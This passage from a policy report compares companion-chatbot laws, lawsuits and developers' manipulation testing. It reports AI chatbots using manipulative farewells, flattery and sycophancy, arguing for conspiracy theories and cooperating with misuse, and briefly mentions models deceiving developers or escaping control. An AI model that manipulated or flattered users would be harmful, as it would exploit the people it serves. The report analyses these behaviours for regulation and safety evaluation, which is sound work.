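| China (in force since July 2026) | Inform all users; remind those who show signs of dependence | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

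The laws define companions differently. SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of how it is marketed, the law probably covers some general-purpose assistants, as Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026).

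New York's 2025 law is easier to avoid because it covers only systems designed to simulate a human relationship by doing all of the following: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). A company could argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot because the chatbot asks about feelings only when the user brings them up.

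The state's 2026 law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is much broader and covers any generative AI that provides ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. Its exceptions for customer service and research tools apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover homework tutors and coding assistants even though they do not cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The objection has some merit, but people also take personal problems to general assistants, and a narrow definition would leave out those conversations.

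China's measures apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they don't provide this kind of interaction.

### New protections for children

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law includes neither limit.

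Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, introduces similar limits for children. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, using flattery that is out of proportion to the context, or discouraging breaks.

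By default, the operator must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It must also limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, end when Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new law's protections do not start until 1 July. For those six months, children in California will have only the protections that apply to everyone, such as the crisis protocol.

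New York's 2026 law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, bans 12 "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. These include claims to be human, flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Chatbots also may not use health or personal information that the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

California requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong expect most apps to rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For chatbots on the web, the proposed rules would allow methods such as facial age estimation, but would not accept a user's own statement of their age. New York requires operators to confirm that a user is an adult before providing any of the 12 features, so an adult who refuses an age check will get a chatbot that is not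 supposed to flatter users or express opinions.

China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other emotional services, and providers must put users identified as minors in a special mode with time limits and parental controls.

### Comparing the rules with the evidence

Reminders every three hours will miss most of the situations researchers have studied. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants grew more distressed about ending their conversations, even though each lasted ten minutes at most. Neither a three-hour reminder nor a two-hour daily limit would have affected them. A time limit could still protect teenagers' sleep, even if it did not make them less attached to the AI.

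Rules about saying goodbye have better support, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells kept people in conversations longer. China's measures address this most directly, requiring the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and not to use further interaction to delay the exit. California's ban on discouraging breaks would clearly cover a chatbot that told a child not to go. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the most effective reply in the experiment, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell the user.

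The evidence for a ban on flattery is more mixed, because sycophantic advice had smaller effects when researchers compared it with neutral advice instead of criticism. Some sycophancy is also hard to call flattery because it involves no praise, such as when a chatbot offers only examples that confirm the user's guess. New York's law bans both "flattery" and "sycophancy" without defining either. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

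There is little evidence that limiting a chatbot's memory prevents attachment, since memory did not make users feel closer to the chatbot in the five-day experiment. Stronger reasons for the limits may be that memory involves storing intimate details about children and that it could weaken a chatbot's safety measures, a risk mentioned in the text of Adam's Law.

Crisis protocols address the most serious harm, but regulators may never learn how well the protocols work. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. Regulators will not be able to tell from that number whether anyone called a helpline or was safer afterwards.

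The independent audits in Adam's Law might find problems that these reports miss, but they are not due until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include the makers of most dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

Penalties also differ greatly. An intentional violation of Adam's Law that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $150 million, while China's highest fine is trivial for a large company. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed a safety assessment before they list it.

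American adults get much less protection than children. In California and New York, the rules for adults consist mainly of notices and crisis protocols. Manipulative farewells would generally remain legal under these laws once a user had proved they were an adult. China's measures protect adults too by prohibiting providers from inducing emotional dependence or using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, although those terms are about as vague as New York's.

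### The Character.AI lawsuits

Before these laws existed, families had to rely on ordinary liability law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character had caused him to kill himself. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, product defects and deceptive trade practices.

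The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government, including its courts. Courthouse News reported that the company compared the case to earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She found that the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that they are. But she found that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output, according to the Free Speech Center. She also allowed the claims to proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of helping to develop the technology.

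Conway left the First Amendment question open until the parties had produced evidence, MLex reported. Some commentators overstated the ruling. The law firm Akin, for example, titled its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway did treat the app as a product for Garcia's product liability claims, but only where those claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed.

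The parties later settled on confidential terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court decided whether the chatbot was defective or whether its output was speech. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and user data would move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

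Rules that rely on lawsuits and fines have two weaknesses when a company goes bankrupt. The company may be unable to pay the people it harmed, which makes claims against a wealthy partner such as Google more important. Conversations that users thought were private can also be sold, and a buyer could use records of their fears and relationships to influence them.

### The free-speech objection

The free-speech objection that Character.AI raised against Garcia's lawsuit also applies to the new companion laws. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that language models are inherently expressive and that Judge Conway overlooked the rights of several groups. It says courts should protect new technologies as fully as they protect the printing press, because early mistakes can persist for decades. The American Enterprise Institute,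 a think tank, also criticised the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court rejected the state's argument that interactive games were different from books and films. A company could argue that California and New York are making the same mistake with chatbots.

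One reply is that a chatbot's output is not speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in the Garcia case that a language model generates text by statistical methods and has no intention to express anything. It also pointed out that copyright law does not protect works without a human author. But listeners have rights too, which weakens this reply. Users still have an interest in hearing an argument if a machine wrote it, and Conway accepted that the company could defend that interest.

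A more promising reply is that these laws regulate the design of a product or the conduct of a business. A car maker can't avoid liability for a faulty dashboard by pointing out that the dashboard displays words. This argument is much more convincing for some rules than for others:

- Time limits, disabled notifications and a working exit apply whatever the chatbot says, so they are the easiest to defend as product design.
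- A duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI resembles other factual disclosures that American courts let governments require of businesses.
- A ban on telling a child that she must buy something to keep a relationship restricts what a chatbot says, but as part of a sale. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.
- Bans on flattery, emotional appeals and personal opinions depend on the content of ordinary conversation. They are the most likely to fail in court.

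New York's 2026 law is particularly vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* describes the law as design-based, but nine of the 12 features the law treats as unsafe concern a chatbot's outputs. Read literally, the law would prevent a chatbot history tutor from playing Abraham Lincoln for a 15-year-old or telling her which paragraph of her essay it liked best. New York could argue that a chatbot simulating friendship with millions of children is more like a hazardous product than a book. A court that accepted this argument might still strike down the ban on chatbots expressing opinions, but the rest of the law would survive because it is severable.

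Another objection to age checks is that they make adults prove their age before they can talk freely with a chatbot. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. That decision concerned material that states can legally keep from children, so it does not settle whether states can require the same checks for conversations about homework or politics.

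### A chatbot that campaigns for a candidate

Most of the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers messages spread "by any means", normally for payment, through in-house work or as part of a campaign. The message must either come from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be both likely and designed to influence an election, referendum or piece of legislation.

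A party's own chatbot that argues for its candidate almost certainly meets this definition. The party would have to label it as political advertising, name the sponsor and the election, and say whether it used targeting. A longer notice must give details such as how much the sponsor spent. The maximum fine is 6% of the sponsor's or provider's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

The regulation is harder to apply to a conversation than to a poster. An advertiser can attach a notice to a finished advert, but a chatbot writes new text for every voter. A label at the top of the chat may be enough, or authorities may decide that each reply is part of a separate advert. To check what the party had told people, they would need the conversation logs.

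The rules on targeting could be more restrictive. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected it from those people and have their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, which includes political opinions. A voter may reveal her opinions as she talks to a campaign chatbot, which then adapts its arguments to them. It is uncertain whether this counts as targeting, because she is already in the conversation when she reveals them. A chatbot that stored her opinions and contacted her again with a tailored message would be much more likely to break the rules. The limits protect privacy, but the evidence on tailoring suggests that they would not make a campaign chatbot much less persuasive.

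The labels probably wouldn't prevent chatbots from persuading people, since the chatbots in the election experiments did so despite a warning. The regulation also does not require political adverts to be accurate, so it would not stop a properly labelled chatbot from making false claims.

The regulation may have a larger effect on how many people campaigns reach. Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU in 2025 because of its requirements. Getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot was already the hardest part of using one, and campaigns there have now lost two of the main ways to invite them.

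If a voter asks a general-purpose assistant for a recommendation and the model happens to favour one candidate, the regulation probably does not apply, because nobody has paid for the message or designed it to influence the election. If a party secretly paid the supplier to make the model favour its candidate, the answers would be unlabelled political advertising.

A supplier that deliberately slanted its assistant for its own reasons would fall somewhere in between. The answers would be designed in-house to influence an election, so authorities could plausibly treat them as political advertising, but they would first have to discover the slant and show that it was deliberate. Article 50 would not help them, because the assistant could comply with it by identifying itself as an AI.

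## Capability thresholds, testing and safeguards at AI developers

Most of the rules described so far apply once a chatbot is in use, but some AI developers also promise to check their models for dangerous abilities before release. Google DeepMind has included manipulation in these checks since September 2025, and its published results put its Gemini models below the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way in April 2025.

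Such a policy might detect a model far more manipulative than today's. It is poorly suited to milder effects because the tests are too small to detect a moderate increase in manipulation and the threshold covers only severe harm. It also does not cover a small open model that someone else has trained to persuade.

### How a threshold is supposed to work

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone plan a chemical attack. It then defines a critical capability level, the minimum ability a model without safeguards would need to do this. Before a new model's first public release, staff test how close it comes to that level.

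Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the critical level. If a model scores below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Suppose the critical level is 100 and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. An alert at 80 would give enough warning, but with an alert at 90, a model could go from 89 to 104 without triggering it.

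Google DeepMind studies a model more closely if it crosses the alert threshold. If the model has reached the critical level, the company must add safeguards such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or checking users' identities before releasing it to the public. Staff test whether people can get around these safeguards, and they write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

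When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may conclude that the release adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves a similar option in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but promises to announce any use of it and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning makes sense for a single release, since a criminal could use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them.

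### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

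The definition does not quantify "substantially" or "severe", and Google DeepMind still calls the level exploratory. The definition also covers only outcome harm, so a model that tried to make users feel guilty in every conversation would not reach the level unless severe harm was likely to follow.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. This omission is strange, because a chatbot that talked many people into somewhat worse financial decisions would cause the kind of intermediate harm that the new levels are meant to cover.

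### The published results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the first full results. The company recruited 610 people in the UK for a study with the same basic design as the later nine-study project by Akbulut and colleagues. In the study, 421 participants talked to a model that had been told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read cards instead. The model had more effect than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour. It was not significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind reported that the results were not near the alert threshold.

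A new model could be noticeably more persuasive than the last one and still be found "not significantly better". Even if 421 people talked to each model and about half of them showed the outcome being measured, the models' rates would have to differ by about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 421) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when the researchers only asked it to help a simulated user decide. This did not affect the verdict, which rested mainly on efficacy. That focus is defensible, because the rate of manipulative tactics is a poor predictor of how many people a model sways. But successive models could use these tactics more and more often without triggering an alert.

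In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with reading cards, was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. At that ratio, if 20% of the people who read cards changed their minds, about 47% of those who talked to the model would change theirs. Despite this large effect, the model was below the alert threshold. The company did not give the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold the model was.

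Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) again puts the model below the alert threshold. The company acknowledged that its tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that people could misuse it at scale without safeguards. It released the model with updated safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking. For manipulation, it said only that it was continuing to develop safeguards.

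A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on the results for 3.7 Flash, because the company had found no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers. Skipping the test avoids a slow and expensive human study, but it is risky because persuasiveness can change when little else does. Google DeepMind decides whether a model needs a full new assessment by looking at features such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its safety tests. OpenAI's March 2025 update made GPT-4o much more persuasive without any known increase in size, and a general benchmark could easily miss such a change.

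### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), so a higher persuasion rating could have blocked a release.

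On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

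Persuasion clearly meets some of these criteria. It is plausible, and researchers have measured it in experiments with tens of thousands of people. It fits the last criterion worst, because most changes of opinion fade over months and a good rebuttal can reverse them. But nobody can rerun an election on the grounds that some voters were misled, and some harms that families attribute to companion chatbots are permanent.

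Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk less priority as their models got closer to posing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve study.

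An AI safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. He said it is reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because it is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a weapons risk. Persuasion is indeed ambiguous, since the same ability can debunk conspiracy theories or promote them. But the difficulty of testing is a weaker excuse now that another developer routinely tests for persuasion, even if the tests are coarse.

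OpenAI gave up its public commitment to test models for persuasion and to hold back any that failed, but it kept working on the problem. GPT-5.2, released after the change, was the only one of four leading models that mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic addresses manipulation through instructions to its models rather than a capability threshold. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

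A model may not behave as its written principles describe. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, nearly always argued for conspiracy theories when its instructions told it to. The constitution's honesty rules also cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, not persuasive essays that users request. This is sensible when a student is practising for a debate, but it is harder to decide whether the rules should apply when an operator gives Claude a side to argue and the listener does not know.

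### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess manipulation, even if their own policies do not. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act presumes to pose a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risks in a framework text for developers.

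The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It mentions persuasion over several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Including decision-makers is useful because a system can mislead them without reaching a mass audience.

For each risk, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It must then judge the result against criteria it set beforehand, add safeguards if needed, and keep monitoring the model after release. It reports all this to the European Commission's AI Office, though the public may see only a summary. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy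 voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The final text partly addresses that concern by including manipulation of large populations in the list of risks that signatories must assess.

By August 2025, the signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess in Europe a risk that it had removed from its own framework four months earlier. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act itself requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it does so.

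Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code leaves companies much freedom to choose their tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows how little a test of manipulation can involve. In a game called MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself. The first model loses if the other guesses the word or has not said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. Because Grok 4.20 did poorly at such a simple game, xAI concluded that it does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

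Doing badly at the game does not show that a model is bad at persuading people, because tricking a small model into saying a word is a different skill. Grok 4 also did badly at the game, but it was very effective at promoting conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. If the Commission accepted this kind of test as evidence, the duty to assess manipulation would achieve very little.

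### California and New York

American laws on frontier AI barely address persuasion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

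A fraud that an AI ran by itself could qualify, because the listed crimes include extortion and theft by false pretences, but only if it were enormous. A chatbot that helped swing an election would not qualify. The law treats deception by a model as a reportable incident only when the model deceives its own developer to get around controls.

SB 53 might apply to persuasion indirectly, because it prohibits large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their published frameworks. A company that had promised to test for manipulation could break the law by falsely claiming to have done so, though it could avoid this risk by not promising such tests. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is aimed at mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Consumer law and the rules on companion chatbots therefore matter far more for persuasion in the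 United States.

### Which safeguards would help

Refusals can work when the goal of persuasion is plainly harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests in which models were instructed to persuade users towards such goals. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 35%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused.

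Google DeepMind, the only one of the three developers with a manipulation threshold, had the model with the weakest refusals. The threshold tests measure a model's capability rather than its tendency to refuse, and the company's framework does not require extra safeguards for a model below the critical level. King notes that the company separately tests its safeguards on topics such as terrorism. In one such exercise, outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI may have got a different result because it explicitly gave the model a persuasive goal, as a malicious operator would.

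Refusals are much less suitable for ordinary politics. In FAR.AI's tests from August 2025, leading models nearly always agreed to argue for controversial positions, and in many cases they should. If a model refused to argue for a higher minimum wage, it would be useless to a debating club, and its developer would be deciding which causes could get help. Training a model to follow instructions better can also weaken its refusals. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when the system prompt encouraged it, twice the rate of Grok 4.

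Instructions to be accurate restrain a dishonest operator only if the developer trains them into the model. This training would be worthwhile in itself, but it would do little to limit persuasion on ordinary political issues.

Usage rules such as OpenAI's limits on political campaigning deter companies and parties that have a reputation to lose. Others will ignore the rules unless the developer monitors what its customers do. Monitoring for manipulative language would be a poor way to find the people most affected, since existing detectors hardly predict how far anyone's beliefs move. Checking how operators set up their chatbots would make more sense, because a hidden goal in a system prompt, repeated over thousands of conversations with strangers, is fairly easy to recognise. However, developers would have to inspect their customers' confidential instructions.

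The contest with coached debaters provides unusually good evidence for limiting the length and speed of messages, but an operator could still run thousands of slowed copies. A general limit would also be unreasonable for an assistant that people use to write code or summarise reports. A limit could make sense for chatbots that contact voters or ask for donations, although nobody has tested whether slower replies reduce donations or signatures.

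### Small open models

All these controls work only if people who want to misuse a model have to access it through its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and use it without going through the developer.

The small Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o at persuasion. By contrast, the most dangerous weapons and hacking abilities tend to appear first in the biggest models, which is some reassurance to regulators. Training Llama 3.1 8B took an estimated 7 × 10²³ calculations, using the common rule of thumb of six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion). The EU presumes systemic risk starting at about 14 times that figure, and SB 53 applies to models trained with about 140 times as much computation.

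Lowering the legal limits to include such models would also cover a huge number of harmless ones, and it would not recall the copies people already have. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. Even industry-wide adoption would not be enough for persuasion, because a campaign or a fraudster may do the final training instead of an AI company.

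Controls on the largest developers are still worth having. Their newest models persuade better than the small Llama did, and their assistants already have an audience, whereas a campaign using an open model would have to find one. For everyone else, it is more practical to regulate whoever runs the chatbot and the channels it uses to reach people, such as text messages, adverts and app stores. For example, a rule about automated messages to voters applies equally to a chatbot based on Gemini and one based on a model running on somebody's laptop.

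### What a sound test would measure

To find out how persuasive a model is, a regulator would need experiments that include people from several countries and measure at least one real action as well as opinions.

The choice of comparison group determines what a persuasion test can measure. Google DeepMind compares its models only with cards. Adding a group that has a neutral chat would show the total effect, and adding a group that talks to a skilled human would show whether the model offers a campaign or a fraudster anything new. A follow-up a month later would distinguish lasting changes from brief ones.

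Testers should try the model as ordinary customers get it, to see whether it manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. They should also try it as a determined operator would set it up, with the best available prompts and a second model choosing the replies, because only this test can show how much harm misuse could do.

The test also needs enough participants. If about half of people show the outcome being measured, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two versions requires roughly 4,400 people per version, by a standard formula (16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03²). That is too many for every minor update. Developers could run a smaller standard test on each update and save the full one for major releases or updates where the small test shows a jump, as long as they do not rely on general benchmarks to detect changes in persuasion.

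Finally, before running the test, the developer should publish the result that would trigger an alert. This threshold should reflect how many people will use the model, since an effect that would be trivial among 10,000 users could matter a great deal among 500 million. The Commission would still need evidence from after release for the severe harms that no experiment can ethically produce.
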